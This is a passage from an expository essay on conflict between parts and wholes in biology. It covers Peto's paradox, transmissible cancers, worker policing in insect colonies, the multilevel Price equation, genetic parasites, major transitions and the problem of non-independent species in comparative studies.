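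Cancer is therefore common enough to count as a regular failure of cooperation among cells. But we can't work out from the cancer rate alone how often cells defect (*d*) or what share of those defections the body stops (*s*).

### Peto's paradox

Comparing large and small animals offers a way to study the body's defences, because a larger body has more cells that could turn malignant. Simons (2025), in *Peto’s paradox’s relevance is off the scale*, illustrates this with a simple model. If each of *C* cells has a chance *p* of turning malignant in some period, the chance that at least one does so is

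1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*C*</sup>

With *p* at one in a million, the chance of cancer is about 1 percent for a body of 10,000 cells, 63 percent for a million cells and 95 percent for three million. Real animals have far more cells, so their *p* must be much smaller, but the model still predicts that the chance of cancer rises steeply with body size.

In 1977 the epidemiologist Richard Peto noted that humans have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live more than 30 times as long, yet their risk of cancer is not markedly different from that of mice. Larger people and larger dogs do get more cancer than smaller ones. Peto's paradox is the puzzle of why this link between size and cancer, which holds within a species, is so weak or absent between species.

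Vincze and colleagues found no significant effect of body mass among their mammals. In their model, a doubling of mass went with a relative drop of about 3 percent in the risk of dying of cancer, and mass accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation among species. In a larger set of vertebrates, Compton and colleagues found that the share of animals with a tumour rose by 2.1 percentage points with each tenfold increase in mass. For malignant tumours, *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates* (2025), the published version of their study, reports a link with mass only after controlling for length of gestation. Species with long pregnancies tend to be large but have less cancer, which can hide the effect of size.

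Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, analysed 263 of these species with a different method, modelling the number of tumours in each species directly instead of first converting it into a percentage. They found that malignant tumours increased with body size in birds, mammals, amphibians and the group of reptiles that includes lizards and snakes, and concluded that the paradox is false.

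Much of the dispute that followed is about what the paradox claims. Butler and colleagues took it to mean that size and cancer are unrelated, which any reliable increase in cancer with size would refute. Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025), in *Paradoxical indeed*, reply that Peto's point was about how much cancer increases with size. Simons agrees, and reads Butler and colleagues' results as a rise from about 2.5 percent to about 7 percent over a range of body mass that works out to roughly 3,000-fold.

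In the simple model, if a small species has a cancer rate of 2.5 percent, a species with 3,000 times as many equally risky cells should have a rate of nearly 100 percent. For the larger species to have a rate of only 7 percent, the risk per cell must be about 1,000 times lower. The model is crude, since real cancers need several mutations, but no plausible refinement would make the expected increase match the observed one. Peto's original puzzle therefore remains, and Butler and colleagues themselves say that birds and mammals grew larger without the cancer burden that their size would predict.

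The size of the remaining effect is uncertain. Dujon and colleagues reanalysed the data from both surveys and found opposite trends in mammals. Larger species had more malignant tumours in the data from Compton and colleagues, but fewer deaths from cancer in the data from Vincze and colleagues. To test how much these results depended on the number of animals examined in each species, Dujon and colleagues shuffled those numbers among the species 50 times, keeping each species' cancer rate fixed. The increase in malignant tumours remained significant in 42 runs, and the decrease in deaths in 45 runs on one measure of mortality but only 30 on another. Dujon and colleagues consider the paradox unresolved, but expect better data to show that large species get less cancer than their cell numbers predict.

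Another disagreement concerns how the defences evolved. Butler and colleagues report that birds and mammals whose ancestors changed size rapidly have fewer malignant tumours than others of the same size, and suggest that selection for large bodies also improved control of cell growth. Compton, Boddy and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent understandings in comparative oncology*, object that Butler and colleagues' statistical model lets a factor such as body size add the same number of cancers to a species however many animals pathologists examined. When they reanalysed the data with their own method, they found no link between change in size and malignant tumours. They also note that a lineage that recently shrank may retain strong defences from its larger ancestors, while one that recently grew may still lack them. A measure of how fast size changed, without its direction, groups both kinds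 of lineage together.

### Fewer defections or better suppression

A lower risk per cell could mean that cells defect less often or that the body stops more of those that do. There is evidence for both. Elephants have about 20 copies of *TP53*, a gene that helps damaged cells stop dividing or destroy themselves. More dangerous cells therefore disappear before they form a tumour, which raises *s* in the terms used for selfish genes.

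The bowhead whale, which can live for over 200 years, seems to rely more on preventing mutations. Paniagua and Joyce (2026), in *Insights into a long life without cancer*, discuss research that attributes much of its resistance to cancer to unusually good DNA maintenance. Better repair lowers *d*, because a cell has to mutate before it can defect. Other mammals seem to rely on prevention too. *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis* cites a finding that the burden of mutations in body cells varies only about threefold across mammals, although their body mass varies about 40,000-fold.

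*Indirect genomic effects shape cancer risk across species* (Butler, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) compares the genomes of 109 bird and mammal species and identifies 3,206 genes in which natural selection is associated with shifts in tumour rates. More than 80 percent of these genes are linked to lower rates. These associations do not show that selection acted on the genes because of cancer, but they suggest that resistance to tumours depends on much more than a few well-known genes.

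### Cancers that outlive their hosts

Most cancers die with their host, but a few survive by spreading from one animal to another as living cells. The canine transmissible venereal tumour passes between dogs, mostly during mating. Its cells descend from those of a dog that lived thousands of years ago, not from the dog in which they grow.

Tasmanian devils have two transmissible cancers, which arose separately and spread when the animals bite each other's faces. The disease, first noticed in 1996, usually kills an infected devil and has greatly reduced the species' numbers. Several more such cancers occur in clams, mussels and cockles, whose cancer cells can travel through seawater.

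To spread this way, a tumour's cells need a physical route into another animal, such as a bite, and must survive an immune system that normally destroys foreign tissue. Cells of the first devil cancer display few of the surface proteins that the immune system uses to recognise foreign cells. Very few tumours meet both conditions, which helps explain why transmissible cancers are rare even though cancer is common.

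Once a cancer can spread from one host to another, mutations that help it spread are no longer lost when a host dies. Selection can then adapt the cancer over many hosts, as it does any parasite. Such a cancer fits the definition of a conflict case only in the body where it began, because in later hosts it is an infection rather than one of their own parts.

### Why workers destroy each other's eggs

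Strassmann and Queller (2007), in *Insect Societies as Divided Organisms*, point out that even in the simplest insect colony, where all the workers have the same mother and father, each worker receives her own combination of their genes. Because its members are not clones, a colony has a source of conflict that does not depend on new mutations.

In ants, bees and wasps, females develop from fertilised eggs and have two sets of chromosomes, while males develop from unfertilised eggs and have one. Workers are female. In most species they cannot mate, but many can lay unfertilised eggs, which become males. A colony's males may therefore be sons of the queen or of workers.

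In 1988 the biologist Francis Ratnieks showed how relatedness could lead workers to stop each other from reproducing. Take a gene at random from a worker, and ask how likely each kind of male is to have inherited a copy of it from the same source:

- **Her own son: 0.5.** Each egg receives half of its mother's genes.
- **Her brother: 0.25.** The worker's gene came from the queen with a chance of one half, and the queen passed the same copy to the brother with a chance of one half. He has no father through whom they could share anything else.
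- **Her sister's son: 0.125 + 0.25/*n***, where *n* is the number of males that mated with the queen, if each fathered an equal share of the workers.

The last value is half the relatedness between sisters, because a sister passes half of her genes to her son. A worker's gene has a 0.5 chance of coming from the queen, in which case her sister has the same copy with a chance of 0.5. This contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The gene has the same 0.5 chance of coming from her father, in which case her sister has it only if they share that father, which has a chance of 1/*n*. Sisters who share a father always share the gene, because a male has a single set of chromosomes and puts all of his genes into every sperm. This contributes 0.5/*n*, so the relatedness between sisters is 0.25 + 0.5/*n*.

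A worker gains from replacing a sister's son with a brother when the brother is more closely related to her:

0.25 > 0.125 + 0.25/*n*, which means *n* > 2

| Mates of the queen | Relatedness to a sister's son | Relatedness to a brother | Favours policing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.25 | No |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Neutral |
| 3 | 0.208 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | Yes |

Unequal paternity lowers the effective number of mates. If a queen mates with three males but one fathers 80 percent of the workers and the others 10 percent each, the workers are about as closely related as if she had mated 1.5 times, so relatedness alone would not favour policing.

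A worker is always more closely related to her own sons than to her brothers, so she can gain both by laying eggs and by eating other workers' eggs. When the queen has many mates, each laying worker acts against the genetic interests of nearly all the other workers. The queen is also more closely related to her sons (0.5) than to her workers' sons (0.25), however many mates she has, and in some species she destroys workers' eggs herself.

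### What comparisons between species show

Entomologists can measure policing by placing eggs from workers and from the queen in a nest and comparing how many survive. Policing effectiveness is one minus the survival rate of workers' eggs relative to the queen's, so it is 100 percent if no workers' eggs survive. In the honey bee it is about 98 percent. Most of the destruction happens within a day of laying, and once an egg has hatched, workers no longer distinguish a worker's offspring from the queen's.

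The needed measurements exist for ten species with a single queen per colony, the honey bee and nine wasps. Five of them show the range:

| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Workers with active ovaries, queen present | Workers with active ovaries, queen absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honey bee | 0.30 | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36.4% |
| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 29.7% |
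| European hornet | 0.68 | 98.0% | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| Saxon wasp | 0.62 | 87.5% | 11.9% | 12.1% |
| Paper wasp *Polistes chinensis* | 0.75 | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.0% |

Across all ten species, fewer workers have active ovaries where policing is more effective (correlation −0.94 on a logarithmic scale), and the pattern remains after correcting for shared ancestry. In colonies with a queen, more workers are ready to lay in species where workers are more closely related (correlation 0.82), which is the opposite of what Hamilton's rule might lead us to expect.

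Colonies that have lost their queen help explain this result. Policing stops in them, and the correlation with relatedness reverses to −0.79. Closely related workers are more likely to refrain from reproducing when nobody polices them. In colonies with a queen, the stronger policing in species with low relatedness outweighs this tendency. That supports the view that enforcement causes most worker sterility in these species today. It doesn't show that enforcement created the first worker castes, which probably evolved in families where the mother had mated only once.

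The honey bee figures also show that suppression can make defection rarer. Policing destroys about 98 percent of workers' eggs, and in a colony with a queen fewer than one worker in a thousand has active ovaries. Laying eggs that others will almost certainly eat wastes effort, so selection favours workers that do not try, and high *s* has lowered *d* over evolutionary time. However, the 36 percent figure from queenless colonies is not a clean measure of *d* without policing, because a colony that cannot raise a new queen will soon die out, and producing sons is then the workers' last chance to reproduce.

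### Policing where relatedness does not favour it

The relatedness argument predicts that workers will tolerate each other's sons when the queen has mated only once. European hornet queens usually mate with one male, yet the workers destroy nearly all of each other's eggs.

*Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, which covers 50 species of ants, bees and wasps, questions two comparisons that biologists had used to argue that multiple mating by queens favours worker policing. One contrasts honey bees, whose queens mate many times, with stingless bees, whose queens mate once. In most stingless bee species all the males are the queen's sons, and in some the workers are completely sterile, although the comparison assumed that workers produce many of the males. The other contrasts the wasp genera *Vespula* and *Dolichovespula*. It looks less convincing once the hornet is included, because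 the simplest account of the family tree is then that their common ancestor already had worker policing. *Vespula* may therefore have inherited policing rather than evolved it in response to multiple mating.

Later comparative work across ants, bees and wasps found the predicted association between policing and relatedness. The association is moderate in the ten species described above, with a correlation of −0.60 between relatedness and the effectiveness of policing. Relatedness seems to affect where policing occurs but not to determine it fully.

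Colony efficiency may also affect whether policing evolves. Workers that lay eggs may do less of the colony's work, so policing can let the colony raise more brood. When the queen has mated once, a worker's relatedness is 0.375 to a nephew and 0.25 to a brother. If only males mattered, selection would favor policing once it let the colony raise more than one and a half times as many of them. But a more productive colony also raises more females, and a worker's relatedness to a full sister is 0.75, so a much smaller improvement can be enough. Effects on efficiency can also select against policing. *Evolution of worker policing* (2016) derives exact conditions under which policing genes spread and persist, and finds that even small effects on colony efficiency can overturn the prediction from relatedness.

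*The Effect of Sex-Allocation Biasing on the Evolution of Worker Policing* (Foster and Ratnieks, 2001) offers another explanation, based on a separate conflict over how many males and females the colony should raise. Workers whose mother mated with only one male are three times as closely related to their sisters as to their brothers, so they can gain by shifting the colony's effort from males to females. Workers lay only male eggs. Other workers can destroy these eggs to remove males before the colony has spent food on them, even though those males would have been closer relatives than the queen's sons.

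In the common wasp, 68 percent of workers' eggs hatch, compared with 82 percent of the queen's. This difference is far too small to explain why almost no adult males are workers' sons, which counts against the simpler suggestion that workers are removing eggs that would die anyway.

### Bodies and colonies compared

Cancer and egg-laying by workers differ in ways that affect what either can tell us about other systems.

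| | Ordinary cancer | Egg-laying by workers |
|---|---|---|
| Who defects | A line of mutated body cells | Workers with normal genes and working ovaries |
| Who enforces | Controls inside each cell, and the immune system | Other workers, and in some species the queen |
| Are the defector's gains inherited? | Only by other cells in the same body | Yes, through workers' sons |
| What failure costs | Often the animal's life | Lost work and food, but rarely the colony |

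A cell must acquire mutations before it can become cancerous, whereas a healthy worker can lay an egg without any change to her genes. Better copying of DNA can therefore prevent cancer, but only a change in relatedness, in the workers' ability to lay or in the rewards of laying could remove the conflict in a colony.

Bodies and colonies also differ in their enforcers. The body's defences serve the same genes as its healthy cells, so no conflict of interest hinders enforcement. But many of these defences are inside the cells they restrain, where a mutation can disable them. Human tumours often have a damaged *TP53* gene, for example. In a colony, the enforcers are separate animals, so a laying worker cannot disable them. However, they could also lay eggs, and they police only because selection has favoured policing among workers.

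Natural selection can make workers better at defecting over generations because they can pass on their genes through their offspring, whereas an ordinary tumour's genes die with its host. A gene that helped workers' eggs escape destruction could spread through the sons that hatched from them. In the Cape honey bee, whose workers can produce daughters without mating, a line of parasitic workers has spread from colony to colony, much as a transmissible cancer spreads between animals.

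When restraint fails, a colony usually suffers less than a body does. Nearly a third of *Polistes chinensis* workers have active ovaries while the queen is present, and their colonies still raise brood. An animal can also carry a slow-growing tumour for years, but a single line of cells that keeps escaping control can kill it, even if every other cell cooperates.

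## Whether one selection structure lies behind all the cases

Driving genes, tumours and egg-laying workers all gain at the expense of a larger whole, and biologists can describe all three with the same equation. But biologists dispute whether the cases share a cause, even for bodies and insect colonies, so the three may not be repeated confirmations of one law.

### The multilevel Price equation

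George Price published the equation in the early 1970s. It applies to any population divided into groups. If some members of each group cooperate and the rest defect, the share of cooperators in the whole population changes over one generation by

Δ*P* = Cov(*w*, *p*)/*W* + E(*w*Δ*p*)/*W*

Here *p* is the share of cooperators in a group, Δ*p* is the change in that share within the group, and *w* is the average number of offspring per member of the group. *P* and *W* are the same share and the same number for the whole population. The covariance, Cov, is positive when groups with more cooperators leave more offspring per member, and E is an average over the groups, weighted by their size. *The Price equation program* (2018) interprets the two terms as follows:

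total change = selection between groups + selection within groups

The two terms can have opposite signs. Suppose two groups of equal size contain 80 percent and 20 percent cooperators. Cooperators benefit everyone in their group, so a defector leaves 1 + 2*p* offspring, where *p* is the group's share of cooperators. Cooperating reduces an individual's own reproduction, so a cooperator leaves 0.3 fewer offspring than a defector in the same group.

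| | Group A | Group B | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators before | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Offspring per defector | 2.6 | 1.4 | |
| Offspring per cooperator | 2.3 | 1.1 | |
| Average offspring per member | 2.36 | 1.34 | 1.85 |
| Cooperators after | 78.0% | 16.4% | 55.7% |

The cooperators' share falls within both groups, but their share of the whole population rises from 0.500 to 0.557 because group A grows much faster than group B. Selection between groups contributes +0.083 to this change, and selection within groups contributes −0.026. Microbiologists study the same pattern in microbes that release useful substances their neighbours can exploit. *Cooperation in Microbial Populations* (2019) describes how free-riders can become more common within every group while the average level of cooperation rises.

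If both groups start with 50 percent cooperators, the groups grow equally fast, so the first term is zero. Only the loss within groups remains, and the share of cooperators falls to 0.459.

Cooperation therefore depends on how much the groups differ. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) measures this as the fraction of the total variance that lies between groups, and treats that fraction as the relatedness *r* in Hamilton's rule. In the first example, the variance between groups is 0.09 and the total is 0.25, so *r* is 0.36. Each cooperator provides benefits worth 2 offspring in total and gives up 0.3, so cooperators increase when 2*r* > 0.3, or *r* > 0.15. Two groups of equal size that average 50 percent cooperators reach that threshold when one has about 69 percent cooperators and the other about 31 percent.

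The equation covers only one generation. If the two groups in the example never mixed or split, cooperators would peak at about 66 percent of the population after four generations and then decline towards zero. This would happen because group A would make up nearly the whole population and defectors would keep gaining inside it. For cooperation to last, something has to keep producing new groups that differ from one another. An animal body does this by starting from a single cell, so nearly all genetic variation lies between bodies rather than within them.

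### The conflict cases in the equation's terms

We can apply the equation to the conflict cases by treating each organism, body or colony as a group and tracking a gene for defection instead of the cooperators.

| Case | Group | Members | Between groups | Within groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | Organism | Copies of a gene | Carriers leave fewer offspring | The driver reaches more than half of the offspring |
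| Transposable elements | Organism | Copies of the element | Carriers may be less healthy | The element adds copies to the genome |
| Cancer | Body | Cells | Animals with tumours die sooner | Mutated cells outgrow their neighbours |
| Egg-laying by workers | Colony | Queen and workers | The colony loses work and brood | Laying workers add sons of their own |

This structure fits drive exactly. For a rare driver, dividing each term by the driver's frequency gives −*c*<sub>trait</sub> for the between-organism term and *t*(1 − *c*<sub>trait</sub>) for the within-organism term. Scott and West's condition for a distorter to spread is that these two values sum to more than zero. For their distorter of strength 0.4, the values are −0.228 and +0.269, so its frequency grows by about 4 percent per generation until a suppressor appears.

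Cancer fits less well because the result depends on the period we choose. Over an animal's lifetime, a growing tumour makes the within-body term large. From one generation of animals to the next, an ordinary tumour adds nothing to that term because its mutations die with the animal. Selection on inherited resistance to cancer acts between bodies.

The within-group term stays small in genomes, young bodies and colonies, but for a different reason in each. In genomes, the reason is fair meiosis. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, notes that the second term for gene frequencies usually vanishes when inheritance is Mendelian and there is no biased mutation or random drift. In young bodies, the cells are nearly identical genetically. In colonies, the workers do not reproduce, either because they are sterile or because of policing.

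*A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2025) models a colony in which one queen does all the breeding. Selection within the colony is then zero, even if the workers are only distantly related to her. The workers' genes can still evolve to improve the colony if the queen carries copies of some of them. Under these assumptions, Twyman and Gardner prove that biologists may treat the colony as an individual that maximises its own reproduction. The proof fails if workers lay eggs or a second queen breeds, and they report that one queen is known to do all the breeding only in some stingless bees and some ants.

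The human example in the argument from evolution has no obvious place in the table, because people's desires could stop matching their reproductive interests without any selection within the body. So even a complete account of conflict between levels of selection would not explain the human example.

### Why instances do not confirm the equation

A short derivation shows why the equation fits so many cases. Each group contributes to the next generation in proportion to *w*, so the new share of cooperators is the average of *w* × (*p* + Δ*p*), divided by *W*. This equals E(*wp*)/*W* + E(*w*Δ*p*)/*W*. Subtracting the old share *P* turns the first term into Cov(*w*, *p*)/*W*, by the definition of covariance, and leaves the second unchanged.

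These steps require no assumptions about genes or even about life. Frank (2017), in *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation*, applies the equation to populations of particles and, as an illustration, to commuters who switch between trains and cars. *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018) computes the equation's terms for simulated clusters of molecules, treating each molecule that recruits another into the cluster as the parent of the one it recruits. Frank has also extended the equation to gradient descent. No observation in these settings could have contradicted the equation, so none of them supports it, and more conflict cases would not make it more certain.

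Critics have used this point to dismiss the equation. As Frank recounts, van Veelen and colleagues compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that the way to win is to score one more goal than the other side. Nowak and Highfield complain that it can fool people into thinking they have built a model. Frank had earlier called the equation a mathematical tautology himself, but he replies that restating a quantity in another form can reveal relationships that were hard to see. His example is group selection, which was a very confused subject in the 1970s until biologists began using the equation to separate the levels of selection.

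Both sides can be right. The equation is useful for organising measurements, but we learn from the measurements themselves, which could have come out differently. With them we can find out how large the two terms are in honey bees or in mice with the t haplotype, and whether the whole or the part prevails as a result.

Even the sizes need careful interpretation. Suppose one type of animal leaves two offspring and another leaves one, whatever group they live in. The first type makes up 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of an equally large one. Its share of the whole population rises by 0.167, and the equation assigns 0.060 of this to selection between groups. Yet an animal's group had no effect on how many offspring it left. The first group grew faster only because it contained more of the prolific type.

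An alternative method, contextual analysis, estimates the effect of an animal's own type separately from the effect of its group. In this example, it would show no group effect. The philosopher Samir Okasha considers it a rival to the Price equation, while Frank sees it as a natural extension. On either view, a non-zero term does not by itself identify a cause.

### Whether genetic parasites are inevitable

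Koonin, Wolf and Katsnelson (2017), in *Inevitability of the emergence and persistence of genetic parasites*, make the stronger claim that anything that replicates and evolves will acquire parasites. They define genetic parasites as viruses, transposable elements and other genetic material that uses a host's machinery to copy itself. Virus particles outnumber cells by 10 to 100 times in most environments, and nearly all cellular life carries genetic parasites. The known exceptions are some bacteria that live inside other organisms and have very reduced genomes.

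Their thought experiment starts from a molecule that encodes its own replicase, the enzyme that copies it.

1. The molecule needs a sequence that encodes the replicase and a sequence that the replicase recognises. The second can be much shorter.
2. A copying error will sooner or later delete part of the first sequence and leave the second intact.
3. The shortened molecule makes no replicase, but other molecules' replicases still copy it. It replicates faster because it is shorter, so it spreads. In a well-mixed population it can drive the full-length molecules to extinction, after which nothing is left to copy it.
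4. A replicase that checked the whole sequence would reject every such cheat. But checking is costly and brings no benefit while parasites are absent, so molecules with cheaper and less thorough checks take over, and parasites can return.

The third step resembles a classic experiment in which Sol Spiegelman and colleagues evolved RNA in test tubes. The molecules shrank until little remained except what the replicase needed to recognise them. Viroids, tiny RNAs that cause disease in plants, encode no proteins and rely entirely on their hosts to copy them.

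Koonin and colleagues also give the fourth step a mathematical form. If a parasite replicates *q* times as fast as its host, a defence of strength *e* keeps it out roughly when

(1 + *e*)/(1 + *αe*) > *q*

where *α* measures how much the defence slows the host's own replication. For a parasite that replicates twice as fast and an *α* of 0.1, a strength above 1.25 is enough. If *α* is 0.5 or more, no defence can keep that parasite out, however strong it is. An affordable defence can therefore work, but it lasts only if parasites keep turning up often enough to make it worth having. Koonin and colleagues cite evidence that microbes lose defence genes more often than genes with other functions.

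In a review published with the paper, Eric van Nimwegen accepted the evolutionary reasoning but rejected the attempt to base it on thermodynamics, since replicating systems use up energy anyway and there is no general reason for them to minimise it. He also doubted that the argument covered every conceivable replicator. Koonin and colleagues defended the physics but agreed that they had no mathematical proof and that their model did not exhaust the possibilities.

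Simulations of protocells, simple compartments that contain several genes, show how much the result depends on good mixing. In *Evolution of linkage and genome expansion in protocells*, a quarter of all gene copies started as parasites that replicated 50 percent faster than the useful genes. The parasites began to decline in the second generation and had practically disappeared after about 16 generations. When protocells divide, some receive fewer parasites by chance and grow better. As in the worked example, selection between groups, here the protocells, outweighs the parasites' advantage within them. Because the parasites were present from the start, the simulation challenges the claim that parasites arise less than it challenges the claim that they persist.

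The argument is therefore quite convincing for simple, well-mixed replicators and weaker for replicators in compartments. It also depends on the molecules copying one another with errors and sharing a replicase. If we should expect parasites in any such system, we learn little new from finding another transposable element, and nothing about systems whose parts do not replicate.

### Transitions among relatives and among non-relatives

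Genomes, bodies and colonies all arose through major transitions, in which formerly separate individuals became parts of a new individual. The biologist David Queller divides these events into fraternal transitions, which unite relatives, and egalitarian ones, which unite non-relatives. Queller, in *Liberté, egalité, fraternité*, lists how they differ:

| | Fraternal | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|
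| Examples | Cells in a body, insects in a colony | Genes in chromosomes, a cell's nucleus and organelles |
| Parts | Alike and interchangeable | Unlike and not interchangeable |
| Do some parts give up reproduction? | Yes | No |
| First advantage | Economies of scale | Division of labour |
| What controls conflict | Kinship | Mutual dependence |

Organelles such as mitochondria descend from bacteria that once lived independently. The genes on different chromosomes cooperate because they depend on the same organism to reproduce. Unlike the cells of a body, they are not copies of one another.

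Cancer and egg-laying by workers are conflicts within fraternal unions, whose members are relatives, whereas selfish genetic elements arise within an egalitarian union, whose members are unrelated genes. Kinship can explain why most cells and workers don't reproduce at the group's expense, but not why most genes don't spread at the expense of the rest of the genome. A single explanation for all the conflict cases would have to cover both kinds of union.

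Transmissible cancers are hard to place in Queller's scheme because they began inside a body rather than joining one. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey proposes another route, in which a lineage generates new components from within and then incorporates them into its own reproduction. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), Rainey uses transmissible cancers and human–AI systems to ask when such components might become parts of a new individual.

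### Boomsma's common cause

The biologist Jacobus Boomsma makes the most ambitious case for a shared cause. In *Superorganismality and caste differentiation as points of no return*, Boomsma and Gawne (2018) argue that colonies with permanent worker castes evolved only from families with strictly monogamous parents, just as complex bodies evolved only from groups of cells that began as a single cell. They consider each condition necessary but not sufficient, and infer that neither transition required a reduction in conflict.

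Boomsma developed the idea in a 2022 book, which Bourke summarises. Two partners join for life, and no new genes enter the group they start. In a body, the partners are the egg and sperm that fuse to form the first cell. In a colony, they are the queen and her only mate. A potential helper is then as closely related to its siblings as to any offspring of its own. Relatedness to each is 1 for cells and 0.5 for insects. In ants, bees and wasps, the 0.5 for siblings is an average of 0.75 for sisters and 0.25 for brothers. Hamilton's rule therefore reduces to *b* > *c* for both cells and insects. If helping stays more productive than breeding for many generations, selection can turn helpers into a permanent caste. In Boomsma's account, worker policing evolves after this, as a refinement.

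Unlike the Price equation, this account could turn out to be false. A permanent worker caste that evolved from promiscuous ancestors would count against it. *Multicellularity in animals* reports that permanent worker castes evolved only under strict monogamy. Honey bee queens now mate with many males, but this does not contradict the claim if they began doing so after workers had lost the ability to mate. In Twyman and Gardner's model, relatedness can fall a long way once workers no longer breed, which suggests why colonies could tolerate the change.

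The scheme also partly bridges Queller's divide, because Boomsma treats the union of a host cell with the ancestor of its organelles as another lifelong commitment. But NHBS's description of his book, *Domains and Major Transitions of Social Evolution*, begins the series with the step from bacteria-like cells to complex ones, which came after genes had gathered into genomes. Lifelong commitment may therefore explain bodies and colonies without explaining why selfish genetic elements exist.

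### Bourke's three decisions

Bourke accepts that relatedness to siblings and offspring is equal in both transitions, and agrees that conflict played no part in the origin of bodies. Bourke objects that a family is not a clone, so the equality does not settle everything a future worker has to "decide", in the sense of what selection would favour. An insect faces three such choices on the way to becoming a permanent worker. With the relatedness values for a species such as a termite, in which both sexes have two sets of chromosomes, they compare as follows:

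| Choice | What the insect compares | Do the others' interests differ? |
|---|---|---|
| Stay and help, or leave and breed | Siblings (0.5) with offspring (0.5) | No |
| Develop as a worker, or as a breeder | A sibling's offspring (0.25) with its own (0.5) | Yes |
| Give up the ability to replace the queen, or keep it | Siblings (0.5) with offspring (0.5) | Yes |

Boomsma's equality concerns the first choice. In the second, the larva gains by becoming a breeder, but the colony may need it as a worker. Adults often control how larvae develop, so this conflict may never become visible. In the third, the insect would do equally well either way, but the queen would get grandoffspring (relatedness 0.25) instead of offspring, and the other workers would get nieces and nephews (also 0.25) instead of siblings. Among the cells of a new body, relatedness is always 1, so no cell loses, whichever one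 reproduces.

A worker can replace the queen only if she mates with an outsider. Boomsma holds that the ancestors of species with permanent castes already lived in closed families, which would rule this out. Bourke doubts that closure came first, because females of many solitary bees and wasps mate with outsiders while still at the nest. Workers of bumblebees and of some wasps still have the organ that stores sperm, and most ant workers still have ovaries. These remaining organs fit a gradual loss of reproductive ability better than a loss in a single step, but they do not show that early workers replaced queens.

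Bourke also asks how *b* could stay above *c* for long enough, because food and weather vary from year to year. Bourke answers that less conflict makes colonies larger and more productive. In a larger colony, each worker has a smaller chance of becoming queen, which reduces conflict further. This feedback could keep helping worthwhile through bad years. If so, controlling conflict helped to create permanent castes rather than just refining them afterwards.

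The last disagreement is about how much damage conflict can do once a body or colony exists. Boomsma argues that the parts conflict over how to divide resources, for example between sons and daughters, but not over how to acquire them, so the whole keeps working. Bourke replies that some workers do less work when they can lay eggs, some kill their queen, and a tumour can disable the body that feeds it. *The geometry of evolutionary conflict* adds a theoretical reason to doubt Boomsma's view. If the same mutations affect both a disputed trait and an undisputed one, conflict over the first can pull the second away from its best value. This would not happen if each mutation affected only one trait.

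Bourke's argument about colonies is stronger, at least until biologists know whether the ancestors of permanent castes lived in closed families. But even if Boomsma is right, lifelong commitment explains why most cells and workers came to help, not why some defect. Defection still arises from new mutations in bodies but from sexual reproduction in colonies.

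## How many independent cases there are

In 144 of the 191 mammal species that Vincze and colleagues surveyed, at least one animal had a cancer that contributed to its death. These species may not be 144 independent cases of parts acting against the whole, because they all inherited their multicellular bodies, and many of their controls on cell division, from the same early animals. The argument from evolution began with a single human example, so it matters whether the mammals add one case, 144, or some number in between.

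### Why species are not separate data points

Closely related species are similar partly because they inherited their traits from a recent common ancestor. *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* (Felsenstein 1985) explains why this is a problem for ordinary statistics. Suppose a biologist compares brain size with body size in eight species that are really four pairs of close relatives. The members of each pair have had little time to diverge, so the second member adds little new information, and the biologist has closer to four data points than eight.

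In Felsenstein's worst case, 40 species form two groups of 20 relatives. Their measurements form two clusters, and a standard test shows a significant relationship between the two traits. But a line can be drawn through any two clusters, and there is no relationship within either group. The 40 species provide closer to three independent data points than 40. Choosing species at random does not help. If two species each gave rise to 100 nearly identical ones, a random sample of 50 would still contain information about only two.

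Felsenstein solved this by analysing differences between relatives. The difference between two sister species depends only on what happened after they split, so it is independent of the difference between any other pair of sisters. Working down the family tree, a biologist can get 39 independent contrasts from 40 species, each adjusted for the time available for change. The gap between the two clusters is then only one of the 39. The method requires a known family tree and a model of how traits change. It is unnecessary if traits respond so quickly to the current environment that ancestry no longer matters, but Felsenstein doubted that this happens often.

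Correcting for species' shared ancestry often makes a difference. Cornwallis and Griffin (2024), in *A Guided Tour of Phylogenetic Comparative Methods for Studying Trait Evolution*, cite a comparison of 566 relationships between traits from 65 studies. Relationships looked stronger, and p-values were lower, when researchers treated species as independent. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no real relationship.

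Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) analysed their insect policing data both with species as data points and with independent contrasts. Using independent contrasts raised the p-value from 0.004 to 0.04 for the finding that more workers reproduce in species with high relatedness. It lowered the p-value from 0.00004 to 0.000006 for the finding that fewer workers reproduce where policing is more effective.

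### One event that looks like many

A related error affects traits that are either present or absent. Maddison and FitzJohn (2015) showed that common tests of whether two such traits evolved together, which use the family tree, can still show a significant association when one evolutionary event produced the whole pattern. They called this phylogenetic pseudoreplication, according to Uyeda, Zenil-Ferguson and Pennell (2018), in *Rethinking phylogenetic comparative methods*.

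Thousands of living mammal species have both hair and mammary glands, but each trait evolved only once, so the pattern can't show whether one influenced the evolution of the other (Gardner and Organ 2021, *Evolutionary Sample Size and Consilience in Phylogenetic Comparative Analysis*). Pagel's Discrete, a commonly used model, nevertheless supports correlated evolution, partly because it does not let both traits change at the same moment. The model therefore implies that evolution passed through a combination, such as hair without mammary glands, that no species in the data has. Gardner and Organ recommend looking for traits that changed many times and checking the result against evidence from other fields, such as developmental biology.

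Independent contrasts have a similar weakness. Uyeda and colleagues simulated two traits that evolved independently, but added one sudden burst of change in both traits on the branch leading to one of two groups. The burst produced a single extreme contrast, which alone often made the traits look related. Larger bursts had this effect more often.

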